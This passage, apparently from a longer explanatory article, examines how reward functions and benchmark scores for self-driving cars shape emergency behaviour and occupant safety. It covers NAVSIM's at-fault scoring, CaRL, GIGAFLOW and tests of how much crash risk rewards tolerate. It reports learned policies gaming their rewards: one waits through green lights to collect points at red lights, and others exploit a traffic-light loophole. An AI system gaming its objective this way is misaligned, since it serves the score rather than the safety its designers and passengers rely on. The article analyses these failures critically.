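# How the objectives given to self-driving cars shape their behaviour in emergencies, and whether they protect the people inside

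## What does a self-driving car optimise, and what counts as an emergency?

In a self-driving car, hardware and software do all the driving, with no human at the wheel, at least under the conditions the car was designed for. Engineers call the hardware and software together an automated driving system, and those conditions its operational design domain, which might be limited to certain streets in daylight and dry weather. Sensors detect the car's surroundings, and many times a second the software uses their data to compute how to steer, brake or accelerate.

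The policy is the rule that turns the picture into an action. It is usually a neural network or a planner, a program that searches among possible paths. Nobody can write down what a policy should do in every situation, so engineers write a formula that scores driving, called the objective, and a computer adjusts the policy to make the score as high as it can. The objective may weigh collisions, progress, comfort, cost and obedience to traffic law, and the weights largely determine what the car does when a crash is near. Whether a car with an excellent score will keep the people inside it safe depends on what the formula counts and on what "safe" means.

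### Policy, reward and return

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard definitions, which come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. A policy π gives, for each state (the car's position and speed, where everyone else is), a probability for each action the car could take. Letting the policy drive produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states *s* and actions *a*. At every step a reward function *R* returns a number, and the sum of these numbers over the drive is the return:

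$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The same policy will produce different drives on different days, because traffic varies. A learning program therefore tries to maximise the expected return, the average over all the drives that the policy might produce:

$$J(\pi)=E_{\pi,D}[G(\tau)]$$

Here *D* is the distribution of starting situations. Engineers can't observe *J* directly, but they can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. Specialists in motion planning and control theory instead minimise cost, which is reward with its sign reversed, so the mathematics is the same.

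In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car earns points for distance covered along its lane and for speed, measured as a fraction of 80 km/h. It loses points for straying from the lane centre. At the end it gets a bonus for completing the route, or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that each metre earns one point, that driving at 80 km/h earns one point per second, and that the car keeps to the centre of its lane. It is about to pass a parked van that may hide a pedestrian. One policy passes at 54 km/h, covers 150 metres in ten seconds, and ends those ten seconds by hitting someone in 2% of passes. A more careful policy passes at 36 km/h, covers 100 metres in the same time, and ends by hitting someone in 0.1% of passes.

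| Policy | Points before any crash | Chance of a crash | Expected return if a crash costs 500 | Expected return if a crash costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | 156.75 | 2% | 146.75 | 56.75 |
| 36 km/h | 104.5 | 0.1% | 104.0 | 99.5 |

With a penalty of 500, the faster policy scores better on this objective, even though it hits twenty times as many people. With a penalty of 5,000, the slower policy scores better. The road and the risk are the same in the last two columns. The formula also applies the same penalty to every collision, hard or gentle, and has no term for anyone's injuries.

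Most published driving rewards have this general shape. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that current models typically use a weighted sum, and *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) sorts the terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Knox and colleagues propose money as the common unit, which requires the designer to put a price on a death, such as the value of a statistical life, the sum a public body uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. Adding everything into one number, whatever the unit, loses the order of priority among the aims, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) argues. Enough progress can then outweigh some amount of danger, as it does in the table.

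Knox and colleagues list manufacturers, taxi firms, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and local residents alongside passengers as parties with an interest in that number. They report finding no research on how to measure whether a formula serves such a group well.

### Where the objective acts

The most familiar use of an objective is in training. The policy drives in a simulator, the objective scores the result, and the learning program changes the policy to raise the next score. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has a version of this arrangement. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator in which to train and test it, and a Critic that evaluates its driving. Gravell, in *Waymo AI*, a personal commentary on that post, interprets the three as policy, environment and reward.

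An objective can also act while the car is on the road. Many planners draw up a set of candidate paths, estimate a score for each and follow the best. A common formula for this is the PDM Score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that researchers built from recorded drives. In the form given by *PlanWAM* (2026), it is

$$PDMS = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

*NC* (no at-fault collision) measures whether the car avoids collisions that the scoring rule attributes to it, and *DAC* measures whether it stays on the drivable surface. Because both multiply the rest of the score, a zero on either makes the whole score zero. The fraction is a weighted average of time to collision, progress along the route and comfort. The planner cannot compute the true score on the road, because it depends on what everyone does next. *iPad* (2025) therefore computes the score during training, by simulating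 four seconds of each candidate path, and trains the planner to predict it. In this simulation, other road users follow their recorded tracks and do not react to the car (*CodeWAM*, 2026).

The last place an objective matters is the decision to release new software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo's engineers run a candidate version through a set of simulated scenarios, score each one for collisions and serious injury, and compare the combined score with acceptance criteria. This score helps determine which version carries passengers, though no single manoeuvre depends on it. Engineers who revise the software until it passes are optimising it by hand.

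A claim that a car "scores well" is therefore incomplete until we know which score it refers to. Developers may train a driving policy on a reward with no injury term, then test it before release using a score that includes one.

### Two kinds of emergency

An emergency can come from the road or from the car. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, has separate requirements for each.

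On the road, the danger is an imminent collision with another road user or an obstacle such as a lost load in the lane. The regulation requires the car to brake or steer to avoid the crash where it reasonably can, and to keep the risk to occupants and others as low as possible. Imminence is usually measured by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres away has two seconds. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, defines imminence by braking instead. In the wording that WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features* reproduces, the risk is imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. For the same car and obstacle, that means a gap shorter than 22.5 metres.

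Scoring formulas also have cut-offs, and these can be looser. In *iPad*, a candidate path loses its time-to-collision points when the projected time to collision falls below one second. At 54 km/h a car travels 15 metres in one second, roughly the distance it needs to stop when braking hard, at 8 m/s², on a dry road. At 108 km/h it travels 30 metres in one second but needs 56 to stop. A path could therefore end its four simulated seconds at 108 km/h, 31 metres short of a stationary lorry, and lose no points under this rule, although braking could no longer prevent the crash.

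An emergency can start in the car, even if nothing is in front of it, when a sensor fails or the brakes weaken and the system can no longer drive as intended. The European Commission then requires a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car should normally slow at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. A later amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change those definitions. At 4 m/s², stopping from 108 km/h takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres. A four-second simulation ends while the car is still moving, so a score based on it doesn't reward the car for choosing a good place to stop.

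The term "minimal risk" suggests more safety than its definitions require. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry from the British standards body BSI, originally described a state with the lowest likelihood of a collision, but five months later BSI had changed this to a stopped condition that reduces the risk. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes the term as basically where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip cannot or should not continue. UN working documents on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, list stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot as possible outcomes. These are not equally safe for someone in the car. A car stopped in a live lane has dealt with its own failure but may now face an imminent collision from behind.

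### What it means for the people inside to be safe

Occupant safety concerns the risk of injury or death to the people inside the automated vehicle. Researchers need separate measures of how violent a crash is and how badly it hurts someone.

Delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact, measures how violent a crash is. The American rules on crash recorders (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) define its sideways component as the cumulative change over the first quarter of a second of the crash. Delta-v is a common predictor of injury because the occupants undergo much the same change in velocity as the car. A car that hits a rigid wall at 54 km/h and stops has a delta-v of 54 km/h. If it instead hits a stationary car of equal weight and the two move off together, each has a delta-v of 27 km/h. Crumple zones hardly change delta-v but spread it over a longer time, which lowers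 the average force on the occupants, so crashes with equal delta-v can cause different injuries.

Doctors and crash researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) to grade each injury by its threat to life, from 1 (minor) through 3 (serious) to 6 (maximal, currently untreatable). A person's highest grade is their maximum AIS, or MAIS. The grades are only ranks, so a 4 is not twice as bad as a 2 and an average would mean little. Researchers therefore often report the chance of an injury at or above some grade.

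"Safe for occupants", "few collisions" and "safe for everyone" are different targets because collisions don't hurt everyone equally. If a 15-tonne lorry travelling at 54 km/h hits the back of a 1.5-tonne robotaxi waiting at a red light, and the two move off together, the taxi's change in velocity (delta-v) is about 49 km/h and the lorry's is about 5 km/h. The taxi's passengers may be badly hurt, but the scoring in *iPad* does not count the collision, because the taxi was stationary and so not at fault.

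If the same taxi hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 54 km/h, the impact slows it by less than 3 km/h. The passengers would barely feel this, but it may kill the pedestrian. An objective that counted only occupant injuries would barely penalise the collision. If the taxi swerves into a concrete pillar instead, the passengers undergo a change in speed of nearly 54 km/h. In *iPad*, hitting the pillar reduces the collision factor to one half, while hitting the pedestrian reduces it to zero.

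An objective aimed at everyone's safety would have to add up the expected harm to all the people involved, where expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity. EU law tends toward this approach, since the European Commission's regulation forbids putting the protection of people inside the car above that of people outside it.

### What a guarantee could mean

Safety engineers do not guarantee occupant safety in the strictest sense, which would mean promising that nobody inside the car ever comes to harm. *Risk Management Core* (2023) cites ISO Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, for the view that products and systems carry some inherent risk, and argues that this applies especially to automated cars because they drive in open traffic. Even the best driving policy can do little for a taxi that is boxed in at a red light with a lorry heading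 towards it.

Regulators compare self-driving cars with human drivers. The European Commission calls a risk unreasonable when the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The UN's draft global rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, require a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the adoption of the first such regulations in June 2026. The choice of human driver matters because manually driven vehicles in general include those with drunk or tired drivers. The choice of which harms to count also matters, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*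 (2025) finds that both UN Regulation 157 and the EU regulation leave some doubt about this.

A guarantee of this sort describes averages over many trips, so it does not ensure the outcome of any one trip. The EU definition also groups occupants with everyone else, so on a literal reading the overall risk could fall while the occupants' risk rose.

Control engineers can prove that a car will not cause or suffer a certain kind of crash as long as stated assumptions hold. The assumptions might be that the sensors detect every vehicle, the brakes work and the driver ahead brakes no harder than a given rate. Safety shields, which override a policy's action when it is unsafe under a formal rule, can rest on such proofs. Constrained reinforcement learning instead holds a separate safety cost below a limit during training. If a proof assumes that drivers behind will brake for a stationary car, it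 remains valid even when the lorry driver fails to brake and the passengers in the taxi go through the same 49 km/h crash.

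## What are today's learned driving policies trained and scored on?

### Copying human drivers

The simplest way to train a driving policy is to have it copy people. In imitation learning, engineers record human drivers, show the policy what the sensors picked up at one moment, and ask it to predict the car's path over the next few seconds. The training program then compares that path with the one the human drove, and adjusts the policy to shrink the difference. One measure of the difference is the average displacement error:

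$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert$$

Here $\hat p_t$ is the predicted position at step *t*, $p_t$ is the human's position at that step, and *T* is the number of steps. The formula has no term for collisions. Suppose the human stopped two metres behind a stationary lorry. A plan that stops three metres short of the human's position and a plan that goes three metres past it have the same error at the final step, but the second hits the lorry.

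Averaging over many drives also hides rare events. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 recorded clips, one of which is an emergency. Policy A is 0.5 metres off in every ordinary clip and 20 metres off in the emergency because it fails to brake. Its average error is 0.502 metres. Policy B handles the emergency exactly as the human did but is 0.51 metres off in every other clip. Its average error is 0.510 metres, so training on this measure would favour policy A.

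Real datasets have the same problem. The *NAVSIM* benchmark paper (2024) notes that about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular set of driving recordings, involve trivial straight driving. A small network called AD-MLP matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes using only data on the car's own motion, even though it had no view of the road and so could not have braked for a child.

Copying also leaves a policy poorly prepared for its own mistakes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes the human demonstrations it learns from as fixed and narrow in range. A small steering error can put the car somewhere no recorded driver went, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Changes in other people's driving also cause problems. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) tested imitation planners in nuPlan, a simulator that replays real traffic. When the surrounding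 cars reacted to the policy instead of following their recorded tracks, one planner's score fell from 89.6 to 82.7 out of 100, and another's from 84.6 to 76.1.

### Adding a reward to imitation

Reinforcement learning lets the policy make its mistakes in a simulator, and the reward can count events, such as a crash, that the distance to a human's path does not capture. Developers can use it alone, or combine it with imitation. In general form, the combined objective is to maximise

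$$J(\pi)-\lambda L(\pi)$$

where *J* is the expected return, *L* is the imitation error and λ sets how closely the policy must stick to human driving.

Jaeger and colleagues describe a 2023 system, from Lu and colleagues' *Imitation Is Not Enough*, that was trained with both imitation and a reward. The reward only penalised collisions and leaving the road, so never moving would be optimal in traffic that reacts to the car. The car drove anyway, partly because of the imitation term and partly because the simulated vehicles followed recorded tracks and could not brake to avoid a car that stayed put.

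### What earlier rewards counted

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, took apart the rewards that researchers had used up to then. A dozen of the publications gave a fixed penalty for any collision, however hard. Some varied the penalty with what the car hit. Another made it grow with the car's speed *v*:

$$r_{safety}=-x\,(v^2+0.5)$$

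With *v* in metres per second, the formula penalises a crash at 54 km/h nearly nine times as heavily as one at 18 km/h. This is an improvement, but the formula uses the car's speed before impact rather than its delta-v, the change in velocity during the crash. It therefore gives the same penalty for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a wall at the same speed. Two publications used collision damage, which a simulator can supply, but the reviewers consider it extremely difficult to calculate for real crashes.

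Some rewards also penalised near misses, usually measured by time to collision. This penalty gives the policy feedback before a crash happens, and Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining it with a collision penalty that varies with severity.

The publications were less consistent about comfort. Nine left it out, and two penalised hard braking. The reviewers note that this penalty may conflict with safety, since hard braking is often the right response in an emergency. Most of the reward functions added their terms together. The reviewers also found that researchers consistently overlooked economic factors such as fuel.

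### CaRL: points for finishing the route

Jaeger and colleagues attribute some bad driving to rewards with too many parts. They retrained Roach, a well-known policy whose reward compares the car's speed, position and heading with targets set by hand-written rules. Roach sometimes learned to wait at green lights. It earned points for standing still at red lights, which lasted longer than green ones in the simulator, so it could earn more by waiting through the green for the next red.

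Their own system, CaRL, has one source of points:

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{t,i}-T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that time step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each *p* is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the points when the car commits a lesser offence, such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, and *T* subtracts one further point. Running a red light carries the same penalty.

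A policy that crashes therefore loses mainly the reward for the rest of the route. Before discounting later rewards, it loses up to 91 points if it crashes 10% of the way along, and up to 6 if it crashes 95% of the way along. Neither number depends on how hard the car hits or whether anyone inside is hurt.

CaRL's reward still produced much better driving than Roach's. The test used CARLA, a simulator with staged near-crashes, on 36 routes of one to two kilometres. The driving score starts from the share of the route completed and falls with each infraction. CaRL scored 64, against 22 for Roach and 62 for a policy that imitated a rule-based planner. CaRL's rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach. The rule-based planner scored 73, but it knew which staged scenario was coming and drove more slowly.

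All of these planners received perfect information about their surroundings, which no real car has. The test also covered only urban driving at up to 80 km/h.

### GIGAFLOW: learning from copies of itself

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy without any human driving data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). They used self-play, in which the same neural network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulation and learns from all their experiences. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, simulated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days.

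The reward has nine parts, which cover reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, position and direction in the lane, speed, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and time taken. Collisions at high speed carry an additional penalty. The program draws the weights at random for each road user, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. Each road user observes its own weights but not the others', so it has to respond to them without knowing what they are rewarded for.

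Engineers can still adjust the weights after training. Lowering the weight for red lights makes the same network more likely to run them. Two cars with identical software could therefore behave differently in an emergency if their weights were set differently.

In the simulator, up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason, so the policy gets practice with bad drivers. The policy itself can brake at no more than 5 m/s², so from 54 km/h it needs at least eight metres more to stop than a car braking at 8 m/s². The simulator detects collisions but doesn't compute what happens to the vehicles during the impact, so a reward can't include delta-v.

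In a test with settings that favoured safety for everyone, the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two numbers aren't comparable because every other road user in the simulation was a copy of the same careful policy.

Tests among other kinds of traffic are more informative. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action, and two to other vehicles breaking traffic-light rules. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and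 the policy's fault. Many of the other collisions resulted from flaws in the simulators. But crashes like the two traffic-light collisions in nuPlan also happen on real roads, and they can injure passengers whoever is to blame.

Later work suggests that GIGAFLOW's method is hard to repeat. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way on the map of a real city. These policies scored lower than GIGAFLOW's on two benchmarks, partly because they exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compared a policy trained on a simple reward, covering only goals, collisions and leaving the road, with one whose reward added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Even after 100 billion training steps, self-play alone did not prepare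 either policy for traffic that behaved differently from copies of itself. The paper credits GIGAFLOW's random reward weights with overcoming this problem.

Other researchers have gone back to human data. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people, and adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues add a small amount of human data to self-play training.

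These are research systems, so their formulas don't show what objectives Waymo, Tesla or any other company gives its cars on the road. Waymo, for instance, has a Critic to evaluate its driving, but a passenger can't tell from that alone how heavily a hard impact counts in the evaluation compared with a late arrival.

### Scoring an emergency with NAVSIM

Researchers use NAVSIM's PDM Score both to compare driving policies and to train them. Hydra-MDP, which won the benchmark's 2024 competition, learned to predict the parts of the score for a set of candidate paths, then chose a path by combining those predictions with a measure of how closely the path resembled human driving. It scored 91.3 out of 100, compared with an average of 83.9 for TransFuser, the imitation policy it extended.

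The score is a weighted average of progress (*EP*), time to collision (*TTC*) and comfort (*C*), multiplied by penalties for at-fault collisions (*NC*) and for leaving the drivable area (*DAC*). Progress and time to collision each make up five-twelfths of the average, and comfort makes up the remaining sixth. *EP* compares the car's progress with the most that a rule-based reference planner could safely make, and *C* checks acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) against comfort limits.

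The scores below are for two emergencies. In the first, a van stops in front of a car travelling at 54 km/h. In the second, a car is waiting at a red light while a lorry approaches from behind without slowing. The scores assume a one-second *TTC* threshold, a comfort limit below 8 m/s², and a reference planner that makes no more progress than the car does.

| Emergency | What the car does | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
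|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van 20 m ahead | Brakes at 8 m/s², stops after 14 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Van 10 m ahead | Brakes at 8 m/s², hits the van at 29 km/h | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Van 10 m ahead | Doesn't brake, hits the van at 54 km/h | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Lorry behind | Stays put, and the lorry hits it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.58 to 1 |
| Lorry behind | Escapes on to a grass verge | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

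The first result is sensible because the car avoids the crash and loses only the comfort points. With the van 10 metres away, braking can no longer prevent a collision, but it would cut the impact speed by 25 km/h. The score doesn't count that reduction, so it would create no incentive to brake for a planner that simply picked the highest-scoring path.

If the car stays where it is as the lorry approaches, it scores at least 0.58, and perhaps full marks, depending on whether it loses the *TTC* points. It scores zero if it pulls on to the grass, even if everyone inside escapes unhurt.

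### When being hit costs nothing

The car loses no collision points if the lorry hits it, because *NAVSIM* does not count a crash as the car's fault when the car is stationary or is hit from behind.

The rule avoids penalising cautious plans for a defect in the simulator. The other vehicles only replay their recorded tracks, so if a policy stops where the human driver kept going, the vehicle behind will drive into it, even though a real driver might have braked. But the rule also excuses the policy when a real driver would not have braked in time.

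The scoring may even affect which sensors seem worth having. In *NAVSIM*'s tests, a policy with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8, while two larger systems with cameras all round the car scored 83.4 and 84.0. The researchers suspect that the extra cameras helped so little because the score discards certain collisions from behind, and they acknowledge that it gives little weight to what is behind the car. A developer who relied on this benchmark alone could conclude that a rear camera adds nothing, and so build a car that could not detect the lorry behind it.

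Other objectives treat the same crash differently. CARLA counts rear-end collisions as the policy's fault, and Jaeger and colleagues list them as one of CaRL's two main failures, in scenarios where another car runs a red light. Blaming the policy may be unfair, but it gives developers a reason to work on the problem. GIGAFLOW's reward penalises collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention no exemption for those caused by others. In one of their tests, the policy briefly moved into the oncoming lane to escape an accelerating tailgater. NAVSIM's collision term would do little to teach a policy that manoeuvre.

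The benchmark also leaves out some of the scenes that would show the difference. Its designers removed every scene in which the human driver's own path scored below 0.8, to make sure that an acceptable solution existed and to remove labelling errors. That would exclude a scene in which the driver drove onto the verge to avoid a lorry, because the path would score zero. The designers also removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, so the remaining scenes are harder than average driving, but they include few emergencies in which people had to break the rules to stay safe.

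Even so, when *NAVSIM* compared 151 planners in longer simulations, in which they could keep revising their plans, the PDM Score tracked the results more closely than a score based on distance from a human's path did. But a high PDM Score doesn't always mean a high score in the longer simulations.

A second version of the benchmark adds terms such as traffic-light compliance and lane keeping. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that it also gives a policy full marks on any measure that the human driver violated in the same scene. This would excuse the car for using the verge only if the human had used it too. At-fault counting has spread beyond the benchmark. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) applies NAVSIM's definition to a very large private dataset and reports the result simply as the collision rate.

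## How much crash risk does a reward function accept?

A reward function can penalise every collision, whoever caused it, but set the penalty so low that a crash hardly affects the score. Knox and colleagues devised a way to check for this before training starts, using only the reward formula, three imaginary trips and some arithmetic.

### Comparing a crash with staying parked

Knox and colleagues test a reward function by estimating the return, which is the sum of the rewards, for each of three trips. On one the car reaches its destination, on another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and on the third it never leaves its parking space. They then check whether the function ranks the trips as almost everyone would, with arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last.

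If it does, they work out how much risk the formula tolerates. Suppose a car crashes on a fraction *q* of its trips and completes the rest. Its expected return is $(1-q)\,G_{arrive}+q\,G_{crash}$, while a parked car gets $G_{parked}$ for certain. Setting the two equal and solving for *q* gives the indifference point:

$$q^*=\frac{G_{arrive}-G_{parked}}{G_{arrive}-G_{crash}}$$

A policy scores higher than a parked car only if its probability of crashing is below $q^*$. People make a similar judgement when they decide not to drive in a snowstorm. Knox and colleagues write the equation in terms of the probability of success, $1-q^*$.

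To compare the result with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance. At the indifference point the car completes $(1-q^*)/q^*$ full trips for every trip that ends halfway in a crash. On a route of length *L*, this gives

$$\text{km per crash}=\left(\frac{1-q^*}{q^*}+\frac12\right)L$$

A 2018 reward function for turning left at an intersection gives one point for getting across, and deducts 10 points for a collision and 0.01 points every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues put the returns at 0.8 for getting across, −1 for staying put until the 20-second limit and −10.1 for crashing. Attempting the turn therefore has the same expected return as staying put when the chance of a crash is 1.8 divided by 10.9, or 16.5%. Because the turn is only about 20 metres long, that is equivalent to one crash every 0.11 km.

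### What the early rewards allowed

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and closely studied ten, dated 2017 to 2020, often writing to the researchers for missing details. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare crashing halfway through a trip with staying parked, and seven of those nine reward functions scored the crash higher. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The table shows four of the nine.

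| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrive | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None |
| CIRL, city driving (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None |
| Left turn at an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% |
| LeTS-Drive, driving among pedestrians (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 3.8% |

"None" means that driving scores higher than parking even when a crash is certain. In the roundabout task, a car travelling at 5 metres per second earns 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 for a collision, so a fifth of a second of driving offsets the penalty. The 2017 reward that came with the CARLA simulator gave one point per metre and, according to Knox and colleagues, deducted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, a penalty offset by 0.02 millimetres of progress.

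LeTS-Drive's reward was the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point equivalent to one crash every 1.02 km. (The table uses a crash return of −2,342, which follows from the reward formula and reproduces the published result. The −515.71 printed in the paper's appendix leaves out the car's speed.) To estimate how often a drunk teenager would crash, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk from drinking past the legal limit. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, driving would still score higher than parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that, so none of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's.

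The comparison is somewhat unfair to LeTS-Drive. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, and Knox and colleagues assumed a crash at the car's average speed of just under 5 km/h. Few collisions at that speed are reported to the police. If the crash happened at 54 km/h and the other returns stayed the same, the indifference point would fall to about one crash in 2,500 trips, or one every 100 km. That is still about 20 times the drunk teenager's rate.

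A reward that fails this test may still produce a car that usually avoids crashes. In every row of the table, arriving scores higher than crashing, so a learning program that finds a safe way to arrive will use it. The ranking matters most when a safe arrival is in doubt. If the brakes start to weaken halfway through a trip, the car can pull over and give up the remaining points, or carry on and risk a crash. The indifference point is roughly the crash risk above which pulling over scores higher.

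### Testing rewards from 2025

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a policy in simulations built from recorded traffic. Their reward gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle, or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The following arithmetic is not in their paper. If we count only these final rewards, and a parked car scores 0, the indifference point for collisions with vehicles is

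$$q^*=\frac{25-0}{25-(-10)}=\frac{25}{35}\approx 71\%$$

Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as fewer than about 71% of trips end in a crash. If every crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist, the threshold would be 62.5%.

This leaves out the points for speed and progress and the penalty for jerky driving. Including them would probably make the reward more lenient. Assuming each step counts once, the car earns 0.7 points per tenth of a second at its target speed, or 10.5 points for a second and a half of steady driving. If it then hit another vehicle, it would finish with half a point, more than it would have earned by staying parked.

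The 71% applies only to the reward. Some versions of Li and Okhrin's system also keep a separate measure of risk below a limit during training, which can rule out policies that would earn a high reward. The version trained on the reward alone collided in two of the four traffic scenes that Li and Okhrin describe in detail.

CaRL, the 2025 system from Jaeger and colleagues, also fails the simpler test, because before discounting it earns 49 of the route's 100 points if it crashes halfway and none if it stays parked. It still collided with other vehicles far less often than Roach did.

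### Why designers don't simply raise the penalty

With 25 points for arriving and none for parking, the penalty needed for a given indifference point is

$$C=25\cdot\frac{1-q^*}{q^*}$$

| Crash rate at which driving and parking tie | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 71% of trips | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,475 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 249,975 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 24,999,975 |

Limiting crashes to one per million trips would require a penalty of about 25 million points. Even matching the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, or roughly one per 83,000 ten-kilometre trips, would require about 2 million.

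Knox and colleagues discuss an objection to penalties of this size. Early in training, a policy drives badly. If it crashes on half its trips, a penalty of 25 million gives it an expected return of about −12.5 million, while standing still gives 0. Standing still is therefore the better choice under this reward function, and the policy learns not to move the car. But a car that never moves gets no practice, so the policy may never become good enough for driving to have a positive expected return.

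One solution is to start with a policy that already drives fairly well, perhaps from imitation. Another is to start with a small penalty and raise it as the policy improves. In the example above, a policy that crashes on half its trips scores higher by driving than by parking only if the penalty is below 25. Once the policy crashes on 1% of trips, the penalty can rise to almost 2,475, and at one trip in 10,000 it can rise to almost 250,000. Training ends with the penalty at its full value, so the final objective has the risk tolerance the designer wanted. Knox and colleagues argue that this final value is part of the task definition and should not depend on how well the current policy drives.

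They did not test the idea, leaving a demonstration to future work. One difficulty is that crashes become too rare to measure easily. A policy that crashes once per million trips has about a 90% chance of completing 100,000 trips without a crash, which would give it an average return of 25. A single crash in those trips would lower the average to about −225. The learning program would therefore need many millions of trips to tell a slightly safer policy from a lucky one. Fast simulators can supply those trips, but the simulated crashes would have to resemble real ones.

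Even a penalty of 25 million would limit only how often the car crashes, not how badly its occupants are hurt.

### Rewarding the habits of good drivers

Most of a trip's value comes at the end, if the car arrives. To help the policy learn faster, designers often add rewards along the way for habits that usually go with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications, which rewarded cars for keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or staying out of the oncoming lane. In an emergency, the car may need to break any of these habits.

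CIRL, the 2018 city-driving system in the first table, shows how this can go wrong. Its reward deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and, on Knox and colleagues' reading, 100 points for every tenth of a second the car overlaps the oncoming lane. Driving at 60 km/h earns 60 points per tenth of a second. If a pedestrian steps out and the car needs to spend two seconds in an empty oncoming lane to get past, the reward on that reading deducts 2,000 points for using the lane, compared with 100 for hitting the pedestrian.

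CIRL also discounts later rewards, so that each step counts for only 0.9 times as much as the one before. Even if the car then drove on forever, the return from swerving could not exceed

$$\frac{60}{1-0.9}-100\cdot\frac{1-0.9^{20}}{1-0.9}\approx 600-878=-278$$

Hitting the pedestrian ends the drive with a score of −100, which is higher than the score for swerving. Without the discount, swerving would score higher if at least 3.2 seconds of driving remained. The discount is therefore as much a part of the objective as the penalties, but publications often leave it out. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only the CIRL paper fully described the reward, the discount, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive.

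Shaping can be safe if the designer keeps it separate from the true reward and follows certain rules. In a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, the designer gives each state a score Φ and rewards only changes in it. Leaving aside discounting, the extra points over a whole drive are

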